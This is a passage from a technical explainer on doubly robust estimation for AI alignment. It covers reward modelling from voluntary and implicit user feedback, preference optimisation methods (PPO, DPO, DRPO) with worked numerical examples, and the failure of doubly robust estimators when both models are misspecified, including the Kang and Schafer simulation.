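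In a further test, Lin and colleagues trained the outcome model on the Hong Kong data with the sign of every response reversed. This significantly harmed the method that relied on the outcome model alone. The doubly robust method did slightly better than it had with the correct responses, which they do not explain. The theory does not predict that a reversed outcome model should help, so the test is encouraging about robustness but provides little evidence about the size of the effect. GPT-4's agreement with human annotators was also low (0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the humans agreed with each other even less (0.17).

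Lin and colleagues also departed from the theory in their experiments by replacing the known assignment probabilities with estimates from a language model fitted to the experiment's texts, because this worked better in practice. The guarantee of protection against a wrong outcome model therefore no longer strictly applies, and the weights again depend on the probabilities of whole texts, which causes the problems described earlier.

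### Reward models from clicks and copies

There is little direct evidence that the doubly robust loss improves reward models for language models. *CausalRM* (2026) trains reward models on feedback that users leave voluntarily. It weights each response by its propensity to receive feedback and adjusts the loss for mistaken ratings. It reports that language models trained with the resulting rewards improved by 49.2 per cent on WildGuardMix and 32.7 per cent on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks. These gains support correcting for selection and rating errors together, but they don't show whether using a predicted loss as well as the weights would improve results further.

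*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes doubly robust losses in its comparison. The paper studies *implicit feedback*, such as whether a user copies a response. Copying suggests that the user liked the response, but a user who doesn't copy it may have disliked it, or may have liked it and had no reason to copy it, as in a casual conversation.

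They simulated such feedback by hiding every negative rating and some positive ones in three datasets with full ratings. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variance in true preferences that each reward model explained on untouched test data.

| Training loss | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| IPW | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
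| Doubly robust, stabilised | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ImplicitRM, their own method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The plain doubly robust loss outperformed training without correction on only one of the three datasets, while Li and colleagues' stabilised version did so on all three. Both losses had to count every response that users did not copy as disliked, which put them at a disadvantage. The doubly robust loss requires knowing which ratings are missing, but many of the supposed negative ratings were wrong. It could do better on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, where missing ratings can be identified.

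ImplicitRM instead estimates the probability that the user liked each response and the probability that a user who liked it would act on it. It uses these estimates to divide the responses that users didn't copy into likely dislikes and likely silent approvals. When Wang, Yang and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen2.5 7B, its HarmBench safety score was 0.84 with no correction, 0.88 with the stabilised doubly robust loss and 0.93 with ImplicitRM. ImplicitRM helps much more when fewer satisfied users act. On UltraFeedback, its advantage in $R^2$ over no correction was about 0.65 when 10 per cent of satisfied users acted and 0.10 when 90 per cent did.

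The proof that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased assumes that the division into groups is correct, which is hard to ensure from copies alone. Suppose users copy 30 per cent of a certain kind of response. Perhaps 60 per cent of users like it and half of those copy it, or 30 per cent like it and all of them copy it. Both explanations fit the log equally well, so the choice between them must depend on something else, such as the form of the two models.

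### When the rating itself determines who rates

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can have a similar problem. In the example with casual users and experts, the doubly robust loss can correct for who chose to rate because the log recorded each user's type, and within each type satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate. But people often press the button because they are delighted or annoyed, so whether a rating appears depends on the rating itself, even among users with the same recorded features.

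Suppose a log contains 1,000 responses with identical recorded contexts. Users gave 30 of the responses a thumbs-up and 60 a thumbs-down. Each row below describes a situation that would produce these counts.

| Users satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 9% | 9% |
| 60% | 5% | 15% |
| 80% | 3.75% | 30% |

The doubly robust estimate is 33 per cent in all three cases. The propensity model correctly puts the share of responses with ratings at 9 per cent, and the outcome model correctly puts the share of ratings that are positive at a third. Both describe the log accurately, so the correction term is zero. The derivation fails at the step that replaces the average rating among raters with the average among all users. Weighting could give the right answer if the evaluator knew the separate rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied users leave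 ratings. In the second row, dividing the 30 positive ratings by 0.05 gives 600 satisfied users, and dividing the 60 negative ratings by 0.15 gives 400 dissatisfied ones. But nobody can estimate those rates from the log, because it doesn't show how many of the users who left no rating were satisfied.

Statisticians usually reserve "missing not at random" for this kind of selection, but the recommender papers use it for any data in which users choose what to rate. In Li and colleagues' method, for instance, the propensity depends only on recorded features of the user and the item, so its guarantee doesn't cover selection that depends on the rating itself. The improvements on randomly assigned coats and songs suggest that such features capture at least part of the real selection.

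Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured the difference between the two kinds of selection. They took language model responses that GPT-4 had already scored and counted the 62.5 per cent that scored at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory. They then sorted the prompts into 18 topics and simulated feedback at a different rate for each topic. When the rate depended only on the topic, IPW was off by 0.2 percentage points. When dissatisfied users were also more likely to respond, up to ten times as likely depending on the topic, IPW gave 37.9 per cent, about 25 points too low. The raw average was 26.2 per cent.

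To do better, they added prior beliefs about how users respond. Their best model assumes that roughly 7 per cent of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to do so. It allows both figures to vary and makes no strong assumption about quality. Its estimate was 54.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 37.6 to 72.0. Over 50 simulated logs, its intervals always contained the true value, while those of a model that adjusted only for topic never did.

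The simulation favoured this model somewhat, because satisfied users' response rates ranged from 2 to 12 per cent and so averaged exactly the assumed 7. When satisfaction had no effect on who responded, the model's assumptions put it off by 12.5 points. An operator can see the numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs on a dashboard, but turning them into response rates requires a guess about how many users are satisfied, which is the quantity being estimated. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that their priors are wide enough to allow for a poor guess.

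An operator also cannot choose between the models by testing how well they predict the feedback. In the main experiment, the two models predicted it almost equally well, but the one with prior information had an error of 8 points and the one that adjusted only for topic had an error of 26. A reward model can likewise predict new voluntary ratings very accurately and still be wrong about the users who never rate.

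The more reliable remedy is to collect some ratings differently. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest comparing the corrected estimate with a small set of responses that humans have judged for quality, and Kobalczyk and Van Der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, recommend targeted interventions to make up for the limits of observational data. For a chatbot, that could mean asking randomly chosen users for a rating. The developer would know the probability of a user being asked, but would still need most of the users it asks to answer, because delight or annoyance can also affect who replies.

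## Learning from pairwise preferences

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Lin and colleagues' method needs a numerical outcome for each text, but Xu and colleagues developed a doubly robust method for pairs. It combines a model of people's preferences with a model of the policy that wrote the responses. Each standard training method also relies on one of these models, but has no protection if that model is wrong.

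### The Bradley–Terry model

Most methods assume that each response has a hidden reward, and that only the difference between two rewards affects which response people choose. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, the probability that response $a$ beats response $a'$ for prompt $x$ is

$$g(x,a,a')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,a'))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. If people prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time, A's reward is higher by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, so comparisons can reveal only differences.

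The Bradley–Terry model is restrictive. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, the model requires A to beat C 84 per cent of the time. It also rules out cycles, which a mixed group of people can easily produce. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. Given equal numbers of each comparison, the model assigns all three responses the same reward and predicts 50 per cent for every pair, however many votes it is fitted to.

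### What PPO and DPO depend on

The *reference policy* is the policy that generated the responses in the comparisons, so it is the logging policy in this setting. Developers usually take it to be the language model before preference training, and they penalise the new policy for moving away from it.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in each update. PPO-based training first fits a reward model to the comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. It then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

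$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat r(x,a)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward of the policy's own responses and $\pi_0$ is the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two policies differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the direct method turned into a training objective, so it has no term to correct the reward model's errors. Xu and colleagues found that when their reward model was overconfident, the policy learned to repeat high-reward tokens.

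*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, has no separate reward model. It uses the fact that the policy maximising the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid x)\,e^{r(x,a)/\beta}$$

Solving for the difference between two rewards gives

$$r(x,a)-r(x,a')=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid x)}{\pi_0(a'\mid x)}\right]$$

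DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it fits the comparisons.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy picks each half the time, and people prefer A 70 per cent of the time. With $\beta$ at about 0.61, the ideal policy picks A with probability 0.8. If the reward model implies that A wins only 60 per cent of the time, PPO-based training produces a policy that picks A with probability 0.66. If DPO learns the preferences correctly but the developer wrongly assumes that the reference policy picks A only 20 per cent of the time, the resulting policy picks A with probability 0.5.

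PPO-based training also uses the reference policy in its penalty, so with the same $\beta$ this mistake would lead it to 0.5 too. But its reward model doesn't depend on the reference policy, so a developer can weaken the penalty without changing the rewards. In DPO, the reference policy is part of the reward formula. Xu and colleagues therefore classify PPO as sensitive to the reward model and DPO as sensitive to the reference policy. Both methods also depend on the Bradley–Terry model. In a simulation from *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO's results got worse as the true preferences moved further from that model.

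A better reference policy often helps DPO, but *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies a problem that remains when the reference policy favours the rejected response. DPO's loss depends only on the change relative to the reference. If the rejected response was ten times as likely as the preferred one and training reduces that ratio to two, this counts as a large improvement under the loss, even though the model still writes the rejected response more often.

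DPO can also fail when the data are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy that has one adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes the second-best response more likely and the best one less likely. If most of the comparisons are between the second-best response and the worst, DPO raises the parameter, and the average reward falls below its starting value. If each pair were compared equally often, DPO would move the policy in the right direction.

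Which of the two methods is better depends on which model is too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that with unlimited data, training with a separate reward model does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true rewards but the policy can't take its ideal form. DPO does at least as well if the policy can take its ideal form but the reward model can't represent the true rewards. When both models are too limited, neither method is better in general.

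### The win probability

Xu and colleagues avoid assuming a hidden reward by estimating how often the target policy's response would beat the reference policy's response to the same prompt:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;a'\sim\pi_0}\bigl[g(x,a,a')\bigr]$$

Here $g$ can be any pattern of preferences, including a cycle. A policy identical to the reference has a win probability of 0.5.

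The data are $n$ comparisons. In comparison $i$, the reference policy independently wrote two responses, $a_i$ and $a_i'$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the annotator preferred the first and 0 otherwise. The direct estimator samples new responses from the target policy and uses a preference model $\hat g$ to predict how often they would beat the logged ones:

$$\hat V_{\text{direct}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[\hat g(x_i,a,a_i)+\hat g(x_i,a,a_i')\bigr]$$

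The weighted estimator uses the annotators' choices:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac12\bigl[w_i\,y_i+w_i'(1-y_i)\bigr]$$

where $w_i$ and $w_i'$ are the importance weights of the first and second responses. The bracket is just the winner's weight, so the estimate is half the average weight of the winners. It is above 0.5 when the winners tend to be responses that the target policy writes more often than the reference policy does.

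The doubly robust estimator adds a correction to the direct one:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V_{\text{direct}}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac12\,(w_i-w_i')\bigl(y_i-\hat g(x_i,a_i,a_i')\bigr)$$

We can test this on responses A and B. The target policy picks A with probability 0.8, so A has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and B a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A truly beats B 70 per cent of the time, but the preference model predicts 60 per cent. When both policies pick the same response, each wins half the time. The true win probability is therefore

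$$0.8\,(0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.7)+0.2\,(0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.5)=0.56$$

In 1,000 comparisons that matched these probabilities exactly, the contributions would be as follows.

| Logged pair | Comparisons | Direct prediction | Correction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two As | 250 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| One of each, A preferred | 350 | 0.53 | +0.24 | 0.77 |
| One of each, B preferred | 150 | 0.53 | −0.36 | 0.17 |
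| Two Bs | 250 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |

The direct estimate is 0.53 and the average correction is 0.03, so the doubly robust estimate is 0.56, which is exact.

Now suppose the preference model correctly predicts 70 per cent, but the evaluator assumes that the reference policy picks A only 20 per cent of the time. The weights become 4 and 0.25. The corrections are much larger (+0.56 for each win by A and −1.31 for each win by B), but they cancel over A's 350 wins and 150 losses, so the estimate is again 0.56. If both models are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 0.62, which is further from the truth than the direct estimate.

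### Why each comparison counts twice

The win probability compares a response from the target policy with one from the reference policy, and either response in a logged pair can stand in for the target's. Xu and colleagues therefore use every comparison twice, once as a win for the first response and once as a loss for the second. This reduces the variance of the estimates without changing their average.

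In the example, using each comparison in both directions instead of one reduces the standard deviation of the doubly robust contributions from 0.57 to 0.20, so the variance is about eight times lower. Much of the gain comes from pairs of identical responses, where the annotator chooses at random. That random choice adds noise when the comparison is used in only one direction. Using both directions cancels the noise, because the two copies of the comparison have equal weights and opposite errors. The gain would normally be smaller with real text, because a model rarely writes the same response twice.

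Xu and colleagues prove that the two-way estimator reaches the efficiency bound if both models approach the truth and meet the usual condition on the product of their errors. The proof assumes that the models are fitted on separate data or with cross-fitting.

### Training on the estimate

*Doubly robust preference optimisation* (DRPO) trains a policy to maximise $\hat V_{\text{DR}}$ minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the policy generated two or three new responses to each prompt at every update, and the preference model compared them with the logged ones. The correction makes the winning logged response more likely and the losing one less likely, by amounts that depend on how improbable the win was under the preference model.

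When the Bradley–Terry model holds, Xu and colleagues can compare DRPO with the two standard methods by proving an upper bound on how far each method's average reward falls below the best policy's. Each bound is a sum of three parts, shown here without constants.

| Method | Penalty | Limited data | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRPO | $\beta$ | $\sqrt{v/n}+v/n$ | $\delta_0\,\delta_r$ |
| PPO | $\beta$ | $\sqrt{v/n}+v/n$ | $\delta_r$ |
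| DPO | $e^{-c/\beta}$ | $\sqrt{v/n}\,/\beta$ | $\delta_0$ |

Here $v$ measures the complexity of the set of policies that training can choose from, $c$ is a positive constant, and $\delta_r$ is the reward model's error. The reference model's error, $\delta_0$, is the typical relative error in the probability it assigns to a whole response.

With PPO and DRPO, the developer can make the penalty part negligible by choosing a small $\beta$. With DPO, a smaller $\beta$ reduces the first part but increases the second. Xu and colleagues show that a suitable $\beta$ adds only a logarithmic factor, so the first two parts shrink at nearly the same rate for all three methods. The main difference is in the last part, which is zero for DRPO if either model is correct. If $\delta_0$ is 0.2 and $\delta_r$ is 0.1, the last part is 0.02 for DRPO, 0.1 for PPO and 0.2 for DPO.

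A second result covers preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. It bounds the difference in win probability between DRPO's policy and the best policy that training could have chosen, and the bound again contains the product of the two models' errors. The result doesn't require the best possible policy to be among those training could choose, which matters for limited policies like the one in Gopalan and colleagues' example. But it assumes that both logged responses are independent draws from the reference policy, so it wouldn't cover their uneven set of comparisons.

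A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, but Xu and colleagues argue that the bounds for PPO and DPO can't be improved much in certain settings. For example, they argue that PPO's loss grows in proportion to the reward error when rewards are linear and prompts follow a normal distribution.

### Estimating a known win probability

Xu and colleagues tested the estimator in a case where they knew the true preferences. Their reference policy was a small language model, GPT-Neo 125M, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews, which completed reviews from their first five words. They used a sentiment classifier and the Bradley–Terry formula to generate preferences, so that more positive completions were more likely to win. The target policy was the same model after DPO training on these preferences. They generated completions from both policies for 25,000 openings and found a true win probability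 of 0.681.

They then estimated this number with every combination of correct and wrong models, repeating the test in 500 simulations. The wrong preference model gave a random number between 0 and 1 for each pair. The wrong reference policy was GPT-Neo before it was fine-tuned on reviews. When both models were wrong, the error was much larger than when at least one was correct, and it hardly improved after 800 comparisons. The error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons when both models were correct.

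Xu and colleagues also ran the test with a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B. The table gives the root mean squared error, calculated from the mean squared errors they report.

| Models | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
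| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

These results only partly match the theory. The error keeps falling as the data grow when the preference model is correct and the reference policy is wrong. When the reference policy is correct and the preference model is wrong, the error should also approach zero, but it levels off at about 0.13. Clipping is a likely cause, because capped weights can't fully correct a bad preference model. Xu and colleagues capped the weights at 100 when the reference policy was correct and at 40 when it was wrong.

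### Summaries and dialogue

Xu and colleagues trained models on two well-known sets of human comparisons. The first, TL;DR, consists of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on TL;DR, using a publicly available reference model that was probably wrong because it had been fitted to only part of the data. The second, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, consists of conversations with an assistant. Earlier work suggests that its labels contain noise that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't capture. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on this dataset.

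DRPO clearly beat both PPO and DPO on summaries. On conversations, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57 per cent of its comparisons with PPO and did about as well as DPO. With a more general preference model that allows cyclic preferences, it did better than both.

Xu and colleagues also compared DRPO with seven variants of DPO. For dialogue, they used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions that differ from the training conversations, and measured how often each trained model beat the model it started from. The dialogue figures below are adjusted for response length and come from the slides *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs* by Xu, Ye and colleagues.

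| Method | Summaries: DRPO's win rate against it | Dialogue: win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% | 92.2% |
| rDPO | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| DRPO | – | 86.4% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 85.1% |
| DPO | – | 83.9% |
| RSO | 69.5% | 80.6% |
| IPO | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| ORPO | 57.5% | 75.9% |
| CPO | 90.0% | 73.6% |

Dr. DPO, rDPO and cDPO are designed for noisy preference labels. On dialogue, rDPO and cDPO did about as well as DRPO, and Dr. DPO was almost six points ahead. On summaries, where the reference policy was the more likely source of error, DRPO did better than all three. These results fit the theory, because DRPO's preference model did not account for noisy labels. Xu and colleagues expect that accounting for them would improve DRPO, but they did not test this.

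Some of the differences may be due to how carefully each method was tuned. Xu and colleagues searched for good PPO settings but mostly used the defaults for DPO and its variants. IPO aims to maximise the same win probability as DRPO, so it must have lost 98.5 per cent of comparisons for a reason other than its goal, such as the wrong reference policy or unsuitable settings.

Language models judged all of these comparisons, with GPT-4o mini judging the summaries and the responses to held-out conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo judging the AlpacaEval responses. For summaries, GPT-4o mini was instructed to prefer the shorter one if it was clear and kept the main idea, which could favour a method that writes shorter summaries. It also made mistakes. One post was about a friend who had used the writer's phone to email herself private photos of the writer's boyfriend. DRPO's summary wrongly said that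 the boyfriend sent the photos, but GPT-4o mini chose it over DPO's, which was also garbled, for capturing the main issue. The experiments therefore support using DRPO to win comparisons judged by language models, but they provide no direct evidence that people would prefer its responses.

### Clipping and the bounded ratio

During training, Xu and colleagues clipped every weight to between 0.04 and 2.5 to limit the noise. A correct preference model still gives the right answer after clipping, so only the other half of the double protection is weaker, because correcting for a wrong preference model requires the true weights.

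In the example with A and B, both weights are within the limits, so clipping has no effect. Suppose instead that the reference policy picks A only 10 per cent of the time. The true win probability is then 0.64, and the direct estimate is 0.57. With A's full weight of 8, the correction would add the missing 0.07. Clipping the weight to 2.5 reduces the correction to 0.02, so the estimate is 0.59. More than two-thirds of the preference model's bias remains, even though the reference policy is known exactly.

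Whole responses can have far larger weights than this, so the theory assumes that no weight exceeds some constant $K$ for any policy that training might choose. Such a constant exists whenever the vocabulary and response length are finite, but it may be so large that the bound is useless.

The comparison between methods also depends on $K$. In Xu and colleagues' proofs, the model error is multiplied by $K$ for DRPO and by $\sqrt K$ for PPO. If $K$ is 100 and other constants are ignored, DRPO's term is $100\,\delta_0\,\delta_r$ and PPO's is $10\,\delta_r$, so DRPO has the advantage only if $\delta_0$ is below 0.1. That is hard to achieve for text. If a reference model's token probabilities were typically off by 1 per cent, with independent errors, $\delta_0$ would already be about 0.11 for a 128-token summary. If they were off by 10 per cent, $\delta_0$ would be about 1.6, and multiplying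 $\delta_r$ by it would increase the error instead of reducing it.

The penalty helps in practice because it keeps the policy close to the reference, which keeps the weights small. But the guarantee that DRPO approaches the best policy requires $\beta$ to shrink to zero as the data grow, which removes this limit on the weights. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can be very noisy when the two policies differ substantially, and that they did not test the method on much larger models.

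### Whose preferences count

Even a preference model that predicts people's choices perfectly may give training the wrong goal. Suppose A beats B in 70 per cent of comparisons. Each person might pick A 70 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent of people might always pick A and the rest always pick B. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the data look the same in both cases. In the second case, a policy that always writes A always gives 30 per cent of people the response they like less.

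Liu, Shi and Sun describe how training on a single combined reward can favour majority groups. They argue that a developer first has to decide what to estimate, such as an average over everyone, the preferences of a particular group, or a separate reward for each person. Double robustness doesn't help with this choice, because it only makes an estimate of the chosen quantity less dependent on one model. It also can't be used to check whether the annotators represent the people who will use the system, a problem that also affects voluntary ratings.

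The win probability also ignores how much a choice matters. If 70 per cent of annotators slightly prefer a confident medical answer and the other 30 per cent notice a dangerous error in it, the answer still wins 70 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained on preferences for harmful content may learn to produce it. The correction term does not protect against harmful preferences, because it treats the annotators' choices as the truth and would move an estimate towards them even if the preference model had predicted a safer choice.

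## What happens when both models are wrong

Double robustness guarantees nothing if the outcome model and the propensity model are both misspecified. The doubly robust estimate may then be better than the direct method and IPW estimates, no better, or far worse. Testa and colleagues argue that analysts should expect both models to be wrong in most applications. They call it *double fragility* when the two models' errors compound.

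### Five pairs of wrong models

In the router example, B succeeds on 90 per cent of easy requests and 50 per cent of hard ones, and the router sends it 20 per cent of the easy requests and 80 per cent of the hard ones. The true value of always using B is 0.70. The table pairs wrong predictions with wrong propensities, using a log whose frequencies match the true probabilities exactly.

| Pair of models | Predictions (easy, hard) | Propensities (easy, hard) | Direct method | IPW | Doubly robust |
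|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ignore difficulty | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Both slightly off | 0.85, 0.45 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.627 | 0.697 |
| Errors cancel | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.633 | 0.70 |
| One propensity far too low | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.05, 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.05 | 0.85 |
| Simple estimates right by luck | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.607 |

When both models ignore difficulty, the correction adds nothing, because equal weights make the prediction errors cancel. The three estimates then agree because both models leave out the same variable, and an evaluator could easily mistake this agreement for evidence that they are correct.

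In the last row, the constant prediction of 0.70 is 0.2 too low for easy requests and 0.2 too high for hard ones. These errors cancel, so the direct method's estimate is correct. IPW's estimate is also correct, because it counts 150 too few easy successes and 150 too many hard ones. The doubly robust estimate is wrong because its correction term weights the prediction errors by the wrong propensities. The term adds 0.067 for the easy requests and subtracts 0.16 for the hard ones, which lowers the estimate from the correct 0.70 to 0.607.

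The product bias explains all five rows. Write $e(x)$ for the outcome model's error and $d(x)$ for the relative weighting error, $1-\pi_0(x)/\hat\pi_0(x)$. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}[e\,d]=\mathbb{E}[e]\,\mathbb{E}[d]+\operatorname{Cov}(e,d)$$

A prediction that is right on average removes only the first part. In the last row, $e$ is −0.2 for easy requests and +0.2 for hard ones, while $d$ is +0.33 for easy requests and −0.6 for hard ones. The outcome model's prediction is too low where the estimated propensity is too high, and too high where the propensity is too low, so the covariance is −0.093. In the row where the errors cancel, the prediction is 0.1 too low everywhere, so the covariance is zero. The weighting errors in that row, +0.33 and −0.33, also average to zero.

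The bias grows most easily when an estimated propensity is far too low. If the estimate is 0.05 and the true propensity is 0.2, $d$ is −3, and the correction turns a prediction that was 0.1 too low for easy requests into an estimate that is 0.3 too high. The error is obvious in the IPW estimate of 2.05, because a success rate can't exceed 1, but the doubly robust estimate of 0.85 looks plausible.

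Testa and colleagues also looked for double fragility in real data, estimating how Alzheimer's disease affects the abundance of 270 peptides. Some doubly robust estimates fell outside the range between the two simple estimates, which Testa and colleagues present as a real example of the problem. In large samples, such a result suggests that both models are wrong, because if either model were correct, the doubly robust estimate would be close to that model's simple estimate. But it doesn't show that the doubly robust estimate is the worst of the three. In the table's case where both models are slightly off, the doubly robust estimate lies outside the range and is by far the closest to the truth.

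### The Kang and Schafer simulation

The best-known test with two wrong models is the simulation by Kang and Schafer described earlier, in which the true mean is 210 and half of the outcomes are missing. They designed it to resemble a study of dieting and later body mass index among high-school students. Each simulated person has four independent traits, $z_1$ to $z_4$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The outcome and the probability of observing it are

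$$y=210+27.4\,z_1+13.7\,(z_2+z_3+z_4)+\varepsilon$$

$$\log\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}=-z_1+0.5\,z_2-0.25\,z_3-0.1\,z_4$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. People with a high $z_1$ tend to have high outcomes that go unobserved, which is why the observed half averages only 200.

The analyst in the simulation could fit both models correctly using the traits themselves, but sees only four distorted versions of them, such as $e^{z_1/2}$ and $(z_2+z_4+20)^2$. The analyst uses these in a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the propensity. Neither model looks wrong. In a sample of 200 people, the regression explained 81 per cent of the variance in the observed outcomes, and its errors showed little sign of nonlinearity. A standard test of the propensity model found no significant problem.

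The doubly robust estimator worked well when one of its two models was correct. In samples of 1,000, its root mean squared error was 1.75 with a correct propensity model and 1.49 with a correct outcome model. The next table shows its results when both models were wrong, along with the results for regression and IPW, which use one model each, when that model was wrong.

| Estimator | Root mean squared error | Median error |
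|---|---|---|
| Regression (direct method) | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| IPW, normalised | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Doubly robust, standard formula | 157.21 | 5.32 |
| Doubly robust, regression weighted by inverse propensity | 3.33 | 2.98 |
| Regression with propensity groups as extra inputs | 2.10 | 1.56 |

The figure of 157.21 comes largely from a few samples with very large errors. Those samples have little effect on the median error, which was still more than four times that of regression. The standard formula did worse with the larger sample. With 200 people, its root mean squared error was 12.96 and its median error was 3.54. Kang and Schafer tried several other ways of combining the models, and none did better than plain regression. They concluded that, at least in some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one".

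Testa and colleagues repeated the simulation in 2026 and got a root mean squared error of 77.6 for the standard formula with 1,000 people, about half the original figure. An average that depends on a handful of samples is bound to vary this much. With two wrong models, the doubly robust 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true mean 92 per cent of the time for samples of 200 but only 72 per cent for samples of 1,000, even though the intervals for the larger samples were on average nearly ten times as wide as with correct models. Regression was far more accurate, but its intervals also fell short, containing the true mean 82 per cent of the time.

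### Extreme weights and a reversed simulation

*Statistical Science* published Kang and Schafer's paper in 2007 with several replies. In one of them, *Performance of Double-Robust Estimators When "Inverse Probability" Weights Are Highly Variable*, Robins, Sued and colleagues repeated the simulation and traced the worst errors to individual people. In one sample of 1,000, a person whose true weight was 38.7 received an estimated weight of 17,068, and the doubly robust estimate of the mean was −2,213. The regression must have overpredicted that person's outcome by roughly 140 points. With the estimated weight, this error lowered the estimate by about 2,400 points, whereas with the true weight it would have lowered it by about 5. Leaving out this sample and one other reduced the estimator's variance from 6,854 to 890.

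Robins and colleagues pointed out that Robins and a co-author had warned about this in 2000, writing that an analyst might prefer a regression-based method when the weights vary greatly. In their view, no estimator is reliable in that situation.

They also argued that ordinary regression is itself doubly robust, with a different propensity model. Least squares chooses coefficients so that the errors on the observed cases sum to zero, and so that they still sum to zero after multiplication by any of the model's inputs. If the weights are a linear function of the inputs, $\alpha^\top x_i$, it follows that

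$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_i\,(\alpha^\top x_i)\bigl(y_i-\hat m(x_i)\bigr)=0$$

The correction term is then zero, and the doubly robust estimate equals the regression estimate. The router models that ignore difficulty are the simplest case, because their only input is a constant. Regression is therefore consistent if either the outcome or the *inverse* of the propensity is linear in the inputs. Robins and colleagues admit that analysts would rarely if ever use a propensity model with a linear inverse, since it can produce probabilities outside 0 to 1. That model was also wrong in the simulation, so it doesn't explain why regression did so well there.

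To test whether regression had done well by chance, they reversed the simulation, hiding the observed outcomes and revealing the missing ones. The population and the two wrong models stayed the same. The table gives root mean squared errors for samples of 1,000, calculated from their mean squared errors.

| Estimator, wrong models | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1.70 | 5.16 |
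| IPW | 204 | 2.54 |
| IPW, normalised | 11.5 | 3.97 |
| Doubly robust, standard formula | 83.9 | 3.40 |
| Doubly robust, regression weighted by inverse propensity | 3.33 | 3.14 |
| Doubly robust, weighted regression with the propensity as an extra input | 2.83 | 2.99 |

Regression went from best in the first simulation to worst in the second, and plain IPW did the opposite. The two versions that build the weights into the regression were never the most accurate, but their errors stayed around 3 in both simulations. An evaluator who can't tell which situation applies might reasonably prefer them. They avoided the standard formula's very large errors because they don't add a separate term in which one prediction error can be multiplied by 17,000.

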